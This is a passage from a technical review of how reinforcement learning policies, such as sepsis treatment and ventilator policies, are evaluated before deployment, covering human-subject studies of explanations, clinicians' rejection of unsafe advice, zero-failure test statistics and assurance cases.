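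The three policies were trained with different rewards, based on blood pressure, the probability of death and final survival. Doctors who examined the recommendations found that many made sense. For example, the policies rarely recommended treatment when blood pressure was only slightly low. In two regions, however, they recommended both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received high doses. Some of these patients also needed a lot of oxygen, and their doctors may have held back fluids to prevent fluid buildup in the lungs.

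In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been too sick for treatment to make much difference. Gottesman and colleagues had traced the same pattern to missing data. These records do contain untreated patients, so a more likely explanation here is that doctors treated the sicker patients within a region, which would make treatment appear harmful. A doctor can see from the figure that the recommendation is suspicious, but not which explanation is correct.

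### Inspecting individual patients

In trajectory inspection, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2021, clinicians compare a patient's actual hospital course with the treatments the policy would have chosen and the results its model predicts. Unlike a table of regions, this comparison shows how one recommendation leads to the next and lets clinicians judge whether the predicted recovery is medically plausible.

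Zhang and colleagues include three such comparisons. When one patient's blood pressure dropped, the doctor gave treatment, but the policy recommended none and predicted a lower risk of death. The patient's lactate was normal, so waiting might have been reasonable. Another patient had raised lactate and low blood pressure, probably because of sedation for a breathing tube. The doctor gave only vasopressors, and the policy recommended fluids as well. Both recommendations are plausible, but the lower predicted risks come from the model that produced the policy, so they aren't independent evidence for the policy.

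Reviewers also have to choose which patients to inspect. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, propose a measure called delta-Q, the estimated value of the policy's action minus that of the doctor's action. A large delta-Q could mean that the doctor made a serious mistake, or equally that the model overrates a treatment because it has hardly any data on it. If the policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, delta-Q can never be negative, so a positive average is not evidence that the policy is better than the doctors. The measure is useful for finding cases to discuss, including cases where the model is wrong.

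### Filtering ventilator policies

Roggeveen and colleagues studied two ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. They had records of 1,118 admissions and trained 69,120 models with different configurations. They also limited the policy to changing each ventilator setting by at most one level at a time.

The restriction prevents sudden changes that could endanger an unstable patient, but the policy could still reach a harmful setting in several small steps. An evaluator should therefore check where a series of recommendations would lead, as well as the size of each change.

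Roggeveen and colleagues then filtered the 138,240 candidate policies by estimated value, and 17,182 performed well under the reward used to train them. That reward combined short-term measures of breathing with longer-term outcomes such as survival. When they varied the relative weight of these two parts, 44 per cent of the 17,182 did poorly under at least some of the other weightings.

This is an easy way to discard policies that are good only under one arbitrary definition of success. But with so many candidates and so few patients, some policies will also score well by luck, and retesting them on the same patients with different weights only partly corrects for this. The remaining policies would have to be tested on new patients.

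### Does agreement with doctors show that a policy is sound?

When researchers have no reliable estimate of the return, they sometimes report how often a policy agrees with doctors. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) compared two policies that choose among the same 25 dose combinations. One came from IQL, a standard algorithm that learns from recorded decisions. The other came from Geo-IQL, a version of IQL that also penalises combinations of state and treatment far from most of those in the records.

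| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with doctors, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps of a stay | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Average estimated value relative to the doctors' action | −0.017 | +0.014 |

Wanjari concludes that Geo-IQL improves on the doctors while matching their decisions more closely when it matters most. The improvement is measured by value estimates that the algorithms themselves learned. The study has no off-policy estimate of survival, so it doesn't show that more patients would live under Geo-IQL.

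The agreement figures also need a baseline. In the AI Clinician's test hospitals, patients received vasopressors only 17 per cent of the time. A policy that never recommended them would agree with doctors on this decision 83 per cent of the time, while being wrong for almost every patient in shock. Average agreement mostly reflects routine situations, as does the fidelity of a surrogate policy.

Looking only at the last steps of a stay is meant to fix this, but treatment near death can depend on decisions that are missing from the records. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022), learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave them only about 40 per cent of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues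 point out that families often decide, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures.

A policy that agrees with doctors in a patient's last hours may therefore have learned to withhold treatment from dying patients, without any data on whether someone had decided to stop treatment. The same recommendation could be fatal for a similar patient whose family wanted treatment to continue. Nanayakkara and colleagues got similar results with different algorithms and when they combined policies by majority vote. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one training run, but none of these policies had data on decisions to stop treatment.

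Agreement has some value as evidence. If doctors often choose the recommended treatment for similar patients, the records contain examples of what it does, so estimates of its effect are more trustworthy. Agreement also makes a senseless recommendation less likely. But doctors may share a bad habit, and a policy that copied them perfectly could never improve on them. The agreement rate is more informative when researchers report it separately for mild and severe cases and for survivors and non-survivors, and compare it with the score of a policy that always makes the most common choice. The disagreements then need individual review.

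### From records to patients

All of these evaluations, including the one from 2026, use records of past treatment. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician would need prospective trials with real-time data and decisions. Experiments such as *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examine how clinicians respond to such advice, not whether following it saves lives.

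A hospital could begin by running a policy silently, storing its recommendations without showing them to staff or patients. This would reveal problems that are not visible in past records. For example, the AI Clinician's database lists laboratory results under the time when staff took the sample, so the policy had some results before any doctor could have seen them. At the bedside, it would have to make recommendations without those results. A silent run would show how much this changes its recommendations, but only a trial in which some patients receive the recommended treatment can measure the policy's effect on survival.

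## Experiments on whether people can judge a policy

People use displays, attributions, lists of failures and estimates from hospital records to decide whether to approve or reject a policy. Researchers have to run experiments with human participants to find out whether this material helps people decide correctly.

### Trust, prediction and discrimination

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is how much people say they would rely on the policy, usually given as a rating on a scale. Prediction is how often they correctly say what the policy will do next. Discrimination is how well they tell a sound policy from an unsound one.

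A reviewer can trust a policy or predict its actions without being able to judge whether it is sound. Someone who watches the sorting arm shred 500 pieces of scrap may trust it completely. Someone who knows that it shreds everything can predict every action, including that it will shred batteries, and may still approve it if nobody has explained that batteries burn. Discrimination means rejecting this arm and accepting one that bins batteries, which is the decision an approver has to make. Prediction helps with that decision only if the reviewer also knows which actions are wrong. Trust is informative only if it is higher for sound policies than for unsound ones.

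Testing whether reviewers can tell sound policies from unsound ones requires showing them both kinds and measuring the share of each that they reject. Both rates are needed because a reviewer who rejects every policy catches all the unsound ones without being able to tell the difference.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, criticise researchers for routinely relying on ratings of confidence or understanding, which measure people's opinions of an explanation rather than whether it works. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) supports this with an experiment in which 100 people saw explanations of an agent's decisions and had to identify its goal. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and they were often highly overconfident. Identifying an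 agent's goal is closer to telling a sound policy from a faulty one than predicting its next action is, because a reviewer who realises that the CoinRun character is running to the end of the level, not to the coin, has found the fault.

### Ratings of PolicyExplainer

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) introduces PolicyExplainer, an interface designed for people without training in reinforcement learning. Besides its chart of action counts, the interface plots similar states close together, ranks states by how much the choice of action matters, and shows the Q-value of every action in the states the user selects. The user can also follow the policy from any selected state to the end of the episode.

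Users can ask three kinds of question, which the tool answers from a decision tree fitted to the policy's choices:

- "Why this action?" returns the conditions on the tree's path to that action, such as a range for the taxi's position and another for the passenger's.
- "Why not another action?" finds the most similar state in which the policy would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
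- "When does the policy take this action?" returns the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

The tree agrees with the policy in at least 99 per cent of states, so the answers are mostly accurate. But answers to "when" questions leave out small groups of states by design. If the sorting arm shreds 41-gram batteries and a user asks when it shreds, the answer would probably list three kinds of scrap and omit the batteries.

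Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer on a taxi that collects a passenger (500 states), a robot called StackBot that carries two boxes to a goal (10,368 states), and a policy that chooses among four drug options for patients with HIV (568 states). Ten graduate students in computer science used both PolicyExplainer and an existing method that answers the same questions in text. They studied explanations of the taxi's decisions, said when they had understood each one, and rated both methods on seven-point scales.

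The visual explanations scored clearly better than the text on understanding, trust and mental effort. On understanding and effort, every rating of the visual explanations was better than every rating of the text (the test statistic was zero). Students needed about 40 seconds for a visual answer to "why" and 98 for a text one, and they abandoned some of the text answers. Three HIV researchers who tried the tool over several weeks also found it easier to use than the text.

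This is evidence about trust and how readable the explanations are. The students interpreted the explanations correctly whenever they finished reading them, but they did not have to predict the policy's actions in new states or choose between a sound policy and an unsound one.

The StackBot experiment came closest to testing whether people can tell a sound policy from an unsound one. StackBot can hold two boxes, but Mishra and colleagues trained it to carry only one at a time and did not tell the ten students this. During ten minutes of free exploration, the students played supervisors who had to report anything unexpected. All ten found StackBot's behaviour counterintuitive, and the explanations helped them make sense of it.

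But the explanation, that the robot picks up a box only when it is empty-handed, describes the odd behaviour without justifying it. The robot loses 1 point per step, so the second trip wastes up to 12 points of a possible total of about 1,240. The students could have concluded that the robot was careful or that it was badly trained, and nobody asked them which. The study also had no StackBot that carried both boxes at once, so we can't tell whether the tool would have led anyone to prefer that version.

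### Videos of a policy in unfamiliar rooms

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can judge how a policy will behave in places it did not visit in training. Their policy had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the top-left one. It usually succeeded from there but usually failed from the room used in the test.

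The method pauses the policy at a random point, and a second, exploring policy moves the agent to another part of the grid. The original policy then takes over again, and the viewer watches a video of what it does from there. Because the agent walks to its new starting point, that point is always one it can reach. The experiment used a hand-written explorer that covered the grid evenly. Such an explorer would be hard to build for a complicated task.

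Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk watched ten videos and then answered ten questions. Some saw random episodes from the usual starting room, some saw episodes with "critical" states, where the policy was most certain of its action, and others saw the new counterfactual episodes. In one task, they saw the start of an episode in the test room and picked the policy's real continuation from three videos. In the other, they predicted whether the policy would reach the goal.

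| Videos shown | Picked the real continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | 4.0% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual episodes | 36.4% | 69.0% |
| Pure guessing | 33.3% | 50% |

In the first task, with ten people in each group, those who watched the counterfactual videos did significantly better than the others, but no better than guessing. People who had seen only successful episodes were right 4 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One of the wrong continuations always reached the goal, and they presumably chose it. An evaluator who approves a policy after seeing a few typical episodes could make the same mistake.

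The groups did not differ significantly in predicting success, which is closer to what an approver needs. The task used two policies, and each could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a person who always answered "it will fail" would have scored 75 per cent, more than any of the groups.

The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out that the videos helped. Each group of about 20 people gave about 200 answers. Detecting a real improvement from 63 to 69 per cent four times out of five would take about 1,000 answers per group, even if every answer were independent. Frost and colleagues also noticed that many participants assumed a policy that does well in one situation does well everywhere. They suggest repeating the experiment with developers who have time to learn the task.

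### Looking for planted faults

When experimenters plant a fault, they know the correct answer, so it is much easier to score how well people tell sound behaviour from faulty behaviour. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent that drives normally until a trigger occurs, such as being in lane 2 and above another car. It then switches to a policy that favours the top lane or, in another version, tries to hit other cars. Participants explore the agent with an explanation tool and try to identify the trigger, in one task by choosing from four options.

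Like the arm that shreds only 41-gram batteries, the agent looks sound until a particular situation arises. But the participants know that it has a fault and that a trigger causes it, so they are diagnosing the agent, whereas an approver has to work out whether anything is wrong. A car that deliberately hits others is also easier to recognise as faulty than one that brakes slightly late.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised experiment on diagnosis, in which 37 people received explanations of an agent's failures and 33 did not. The hypotheses were that explanations would help people recognise the causes, lower their mental effort, and raise their satisfaction and trust. Higher trust is a strange aim, because someone who has just learned why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less. A study that counts higher trust as a success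 could therefore favour explanations that hide the problem.

Another way to avoid ratings is to measure what people can do with an explanation. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people correct a real robot arm by demonstrating the task, either after watching its behaviour or after an explanation of which features it is uncertain about. The hypothesis is that the robot learns a better reward from demonstrations given after the explanation. This tests whether people can help repair a policy, but they might give good demonstrations without being able to judge whether the original policy was fit for use.

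In a study from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move, first without explanations and then with them. Because the explanations always came second, practice could account for part of any improvement. The participants also had to say whether an explanation contained invented details, which is useful because a fluent explanation can be wrong.

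### How often doctors stop unsafe advice

The most direct evidence on whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care room. The room contained a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then revise the doses. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

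The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a trained policy. They wrote four safe and two unsafe ones for each physician, and told the physicians that the tool had performed well on past records. The unsafe recommendations were extreme over- or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| After seeing the recommendation | Safe (152 trials) | Unsafe (76 trials) |
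|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose, ml per hour | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average number of glances at the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

The physicians could clearly tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, but they let through about one unsafe recommendation in six. The study's abstract gives a higher rejection rate for unsafe recommendations, 92 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for safe ones. However, only the 92 per cent includes cases where the physician just asked for a second opinion. If those cases were also counted for safe recommendations, their rate would be between 36 and 65 per cent.

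How useful this supervision is depends on how common unsafe advice is. Unsafe advice made up a third of the recommendations in the experiment, so about 63 of the 107 that physicians stopped were unsafe. If a real system gave unsafe advice once in 100 recommendations, and physicians stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe advice, unsafe advice would make up 0.24 per cent of what they let through instead of 1 per cent. That would be an improvement, but 97 per cent of the recommendations they stopped would be safe, and physicians who kept stopping good advice might well start responding to recommendations differently.

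Stopping a recommendation doesn't mean that it had no effect. Festor and colleagues measured influence as

$$\frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Suppose a physician intends to give 0.10 units of a vasopressor, sees a recommendation of 0.50, and settles on 0.18. The influence is only 0.2, and the physician may firmly reject the 0.50, yet the dose has almost doubled. The table shows something similar: vasopressor doses changed eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice.

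Explanations were available on the screen, including the most important inputs and the predicted change in the risk of death. The 19 physicians for whom eye-tracking worked looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but not at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart or the monitor to investigate. Most had probably noticed that the dose was far from their own. In one unsafe trial per physician, the nurse then argued for the recommendation up to three times, and two junior physicians gave in.

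The 83 per cent is probably too high for subtler errors, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses they chose may have inflated it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) cites a much worse result from dermatology, where 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong advice from an AI system.

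The physicians also judged individual recommendations, not the policy as a whole. If a policy gives unsafe advice once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who sees six of its recommendations has a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing only safe ones. A good physician may catch an unsafe dose at the bedside, but could not have rejected the policy beforehand after seeing only six safe recommendations.

### Advice with no known right answer

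The 2023 prescribing experiment used real recommendations from the AI Clinician. Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer, the first four as practice. For each case, the doctors saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw different versions of the same case, so the researchers could compare the prescriptions.

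Seeing the AI's doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with seeing the data alone. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The average shift for vasopressors was 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation made no measurable difference to either shift. These shifts count changes in both directions, so part of them may reflect disagreement between doctors.

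The explanation listed the five measurements closest to the average for the patient's cluster. This shows why the system grouped the patient with certain others, but not why the recommended dose is good for that group. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the advice. Doctors' ratings of an explanation are therefore a poor guide even to how much it influences them. Since nobody knew the best dose for these patients, the study can't show whether the influence was good or bad, or how often doctors rejected unsafe advice.

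*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* studied how clinicians make such decisions. It rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients each, one without the AI and three with it. The clinicians chose whether to raise, lower or keep each of the two treatments. They rated the AI's advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with an explanation of which measurements mattered, but they were no more likely to follow it.

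They agreed fully with the AI in about 42 per cent of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33 per cent when they did not. Each version of the display was used for 24 decisions, so the difference is only two decisions. Agreement is also weak evidence of influence, because in two of the four cases the AI recommended what most senior physicians had chosen without it.

The recordings were more informative than the agreement rates. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three either accepted or rejected its advice as a whole, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve negotiated, for example by taking the advice on vasopressors but not on fluids, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see whether they worked. This may be sensible, but the resulting mixture of the AI's advice and the doctor's own plan is a treatment policy that nobody has evaluated. An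 estimate of survival under the AI's recommendations doesn't apply to it.

### Recognising an unusual action as wrong

Clinicians in the think-aloud study often rejected advice because it departed from guidelines or from their own habits. Eight said they expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. One called it nonsensical to start vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was not low. The researchers point out that some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so nobody could say whether the AI was wrong. But a clinician who compared a very small fluid dose to "sprinkling water on her" had found a real oddity, caused by how the system groups doses into levels.

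Festor and colleagues describe a "mysterious oracle" dilemma, in which advice that departs from usual practice may be better on average but harmful in a particular case, and the person deciding can't tell when it will be harmful. The physicians in their study chose widely different doses for the same patient before seeing any advice. A reviewer who rejects recommendations for being far from usual practice will catch extreme doses but also block many of the recommendations that would make the policy worth having.

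People without expert knowledge also have trouble judging agents in simpler tasks. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn. The viewers often mistook exploration for random behaviour or concluded that the agent was not learning, and they tended to equate visible success with learning. An approver normally sees a policy after training, when it no longer needs to explore. But the same habits could lead an approver to reject a sound policy because it takes an odd-looking detour, or to approve an unsound one because it reaches its goal in every video.

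A direct test of whether reviewers approve the right policies would give them sound and unsound policies with about the same return, without saying how many were faulty. Some of the sound policies would act in surprising ways. One group of reviewers would see explanations of the policies, and the other would see only ordinary recordings. Each group would need to make about 150 independent judgements for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 75 per cent correct decisions. The researchers would also have to know which policies were sound, which is possible in small tasks where a model checker can compute the answer. Nobody can compute it for sepsis treatment, so the only faults researchers can plant there are recommendations that most specialists already consider wrong.

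## How much testing supports a decision to deploy

A reviewer who checks six of a policy's decisions will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 decisions. An automated test can check many more, and a short calculation gives the number needed to support a given claim about the failure rate.

### Bounds from a test without failures

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of all episodes. If the episodes are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

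$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, 300 episodes without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, while a claim of below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000. A test that allows for one failure needs about 475 episodes to support the 1 per cent claim.

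*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 per cent confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have at most a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. This is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on the evaluator's starting belief. Suppose a policy is either sound and fails once in 10,000 episodes, or faulty and fails once in 100. If the evaluator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of a fault, 300 episodes without a failure reduce it to 0.6 per cent. If nine in ten policies from this training process are faulty, the same result leaves a 31 per cent chance of a fault. Because people rarely agree on a starting belief, the paper studies a conservative method that requires only a partial one, such as 80 per cent confidence in some bound, and assumes the least favourable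 starting belief consistent with it.

For rare and serious failures, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Researchers at the American research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take more than twelve years to drive that far.

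Targeted tests can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example of a software bug that appears in 1 per cent of runs. If a targeted test makes it appear in 30 per cent, the number of clean runs needed to be 99 per cent confident that the bug is fixed falls from 458 to 13.

In the scrap yard where one item in 10,000 is a battery, a tester would need three million random items to show that the arm shreds a battery less than once per million items. If the tester instead puts 300 different batteries on the belt and the arm bins them all, the failure rate per battery is below 1 per cent. Multiplying this by the share of batteries gives the same limit of one in a million items. The shortcut works only if the figure for the share of batteries is reliable and the test batteries resemble those that arrive at the yard. It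 also doesn't test for failures with other items.

Whether a bound of one fire per million items is good enough depends on how many items the yard handles. At 20,000 items a day, two of them batteries, the bound allows one fire every 50 days. To support a claim of less than one fire in ten years, the tester would need to try about 22,000 batteries.

### Independent episodes from the conditions of use

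*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simple calculation assumes the same probability of failure in every run. It also cites a claim that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The simple calculation gives 22 runs, so the figure of 14 must depend on further assumptions about how the system fails.

The episodes must also be independent samples from the conditions the claim covers. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) includes this requirement in its formal problem definition, where the conditions can include the objects, lighting, background and robot position. Running ten room layouts 30 times each produces 300 episodes, but these may contain little more information than ten episodes. If the layout decides the outcome, the upper bound is about 26 per cent instead of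 1 per cent. If every layout comes from an empty building, the episodes don't support a claim about a crowded one, however many there are.

Failures can also be correlated over time, for example when a sensor stays dirty for several runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) accounts for this. In its analysis of self-driving cars, the confidence in a bound depends on both the number of failures and whether any were consecutive.

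### Intervals for ordinary success rates

Many robot policies fail so often that evaluators estimate a success rate instead of bounding a rare failure. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, gives the approximate 95 per cent intervals for a single task:

| Episodes | True success rate of 50% | True success rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±30 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |

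Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that with 20 trials per policy and a difference of 18 percentage points, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better. It recommends about 100 real trials for each success rate reported.

A bootstrap interval uses the recorded outcomes to estimate how much the success rate would vary if the test were repeated. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) draws n outcomes at random from the n recorded ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the success rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the results. The method doesn't work when the test contains no failures, because every resample is then perfect and the interval has a width of zero. After ten successes out of ten, the bootstrap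 would give a failure rate of zero with no uncertainty, while the exact calculation allows a rate of up to 26 per cent.

Evaluators who check an ordinary confidence interval after every trial, and stop as soon as the answer looks clear, are more likely to reach a false conclusion. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a sequential test that remains valid however often the evaluator checks the results. The test needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests to separate two policies. Giving partial credit for progress on a task separated them faster than counting only full successes. This helps evaluators decide which policy is better, but a policy with more partial credit may still have worse rare failures.

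### One trained policy or the training method

All of these numbers describe a single trained network. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) ran 1,800 real-world robot trials. It tested each policy 50 times on real robots and usually 200 times in simulation for every task and test condition. The real-world comparisons were blind and in random order, but the team emphasises that its intervals apply to each saved policy and don't account for the randomness of training.

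Training the same network again with another random seed can produce a different policy, as 18 of the hundred taxi policies showed. A company that will deploy one fixed network needs to test that network. If it plans to retrain every month, it needs to test several independently trained policies to get evidence about the training method.

In an invented example, eight training runs of the sorting arm give returns of 12, 480, 485, 490, 492, 494, 496 and 499. The mean is 431, which is far from the return of any run. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter and averages the rest, which gives 490. It is a stable way to compare methods from a few runs because one extreme result can't dominate it. But it leaves out the run that failed completely, which is the result that someone who retrains the arm every month most needs to know about. With one failure in eight runs, the method's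 true failure rate in training could be as high as 47 per cent.

To compute a bootstrap interval for a training method, an evaluator should resample whole training runs. If eight runs each produce one policy and each policy is tested for 100 episodes, resampling episodes would treat the results as 800 independent samples of the method, when there are only eight.

### Why the best of several needs a fresh test

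Suppose ten training runs produce policies that all succeed 90 per cent of the time, and an engineer tests each on 50 episodes. By luck alone, the highest of the ten scores will average about 96 per cent. Reporting that score as the chosen policy's success rate overstates its ability, even though every test was fair.

The same problem affects tests without failures. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes has a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 in a row. With ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes all 300 is about 40 per cent. The engineer can correct for this by requiring about 530 clean episodes from each policy instead of 300, or by choosing one policy first and testing only that one on 300 new episodes.

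*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines both precautions. It searches for the policy that communicates least while performing about as well as a reference policy with full information. The final decision is based on running both policies on the same new scenarios. Scenarios where both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference in success rate. A policy passes if the lower bound on that difference, corrected for the number of candidates, is no worse than −5 percentage points.

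### Assurance cases

A failure rate alone can't justify deployment, because someone has to decide which failures matter and whether the tests cover them. An assurance case sets out this reasoning. It starts with a claim limited to a stated use, lists the hazards, turns each hazard into a requirement, and links every requirement to evidence. It should also record what remains uncertain. For the sorting arm, part of the case might look like this:

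| Requirement | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Shreds fewer than 1 in 100 batteries | 300 different batteries, all binned | New types of battery |
| Does not depend on wrapper colour | Tests with grey batteries and orange scrap | Other misleading cues |
| Works with a dusty lens | Noise sweep up to the worst dust in the yard's records | Dirt that covers only part of the lens |
| Bins all battery-shaped items of 35 to 45 grams | Proof over the whole range | Errors in the weight reading |

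The claim would cover this yard, this camera and this belt speed. If the yard began to take household electronics, the first row would still hold for the same types of battery. But a hundred times as many batteries would arrive, so someone would have to decide again whether 1 in 100 is acceptable.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a procedure from the University of York for building such a case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. If verification finds a problem, the developers return to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the procedure to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the procedure should produce.

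Festor and colleagues followed AMLAS when they turned four sepsis hazards into penalties for the AI Clinician. They also listed doubts about each hazard's definition, such as the lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure. They hoped the work would inform regulators, and noted that the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed a framework for the whole life of such products.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

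AMLAS was written for systems that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies. A policy generates its own data by acting, so the data stage produces three plans instead of datasets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one for an independent verification team. The developers don't see the verification plan, so they can't tune the policy to it.

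Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones. The verification team ran random trials, then trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used 5,000 further trials to estimate a Markov chain for model checking.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers, random starts | Verifiers, random starts | Verifiers, near obstacle | Model checking |
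|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed with random starts but failed two requirements near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage to revise the plans. The targeted testing was clearly worthwhile, but the evidence for the pass was weaker than they suggest.

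The 60.8 per cent comes from 500 trials and has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true rate could easily be below 60. Even if 60.8 per cent were right, the team would need roughly 10,000 trials to confirm that the rate exceeds 60. Model checking doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the chain's probabilities are also estimates. Sampling error also means that 57.6 per cent in 250 trials is not clear evidence that the vehicle reaches the goal less often when it starts near the obstacle.

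The unsafe-zone tests don't match their requirement. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the team reported an average across missions. If the vehicle spent 5 steps there in four missions out of five and 57 in the fifth, the average would be about 15 even though a fifth of the missions broke the rule. The team should have counted the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

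The printed formulas for model checking also swap the codes for collision and success, so they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions and success in at most 10 per cent. The reported results suggest that the team computed the right quantities. But an assurance case depends on correctly translating each hazard into a requirement and each requirement into a test, so somebody should check every step, including the formulas.

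If the developers retrain the vehicle after seeing these results, they know where the verification team tested it, so the new policy needs new verification trials for the same reason that the best of ten policies does.

### Releasing a policy in stages

Some evidence can come only from use, and releasing a policy in stages limits the harm while people collect that evidence. The policy can first run silently beside the existing controller, as a hospital could do with treatment recommendations. Next, it can offer advice that a person can refuse. It can then get limited authority, for example over low-speed driving, with a fallback that takes over when something goes wrong.

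During a silent run, engineers can review each disagreement with the existing controller. For the sorting arm, this is almost a full test, because the next item doesn't depend on the last action. For a vehicle, whose actions affect its next state, a silent run covers only situations that the existing driver gets into. When the policy only gives advice, people can reject unsafe recommendations, but the physicians in the simulated intensive care room let through about one in six.

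A fallback has to work from the states in which it takes over. Stopping a conveyor belt is safe at any time, but a backup driver who takes control of a car already going too fast for a bend can't prevent the crash. Testers should therefore trigger the fallback at many points in an episode, especially when the situation is already dangerous.

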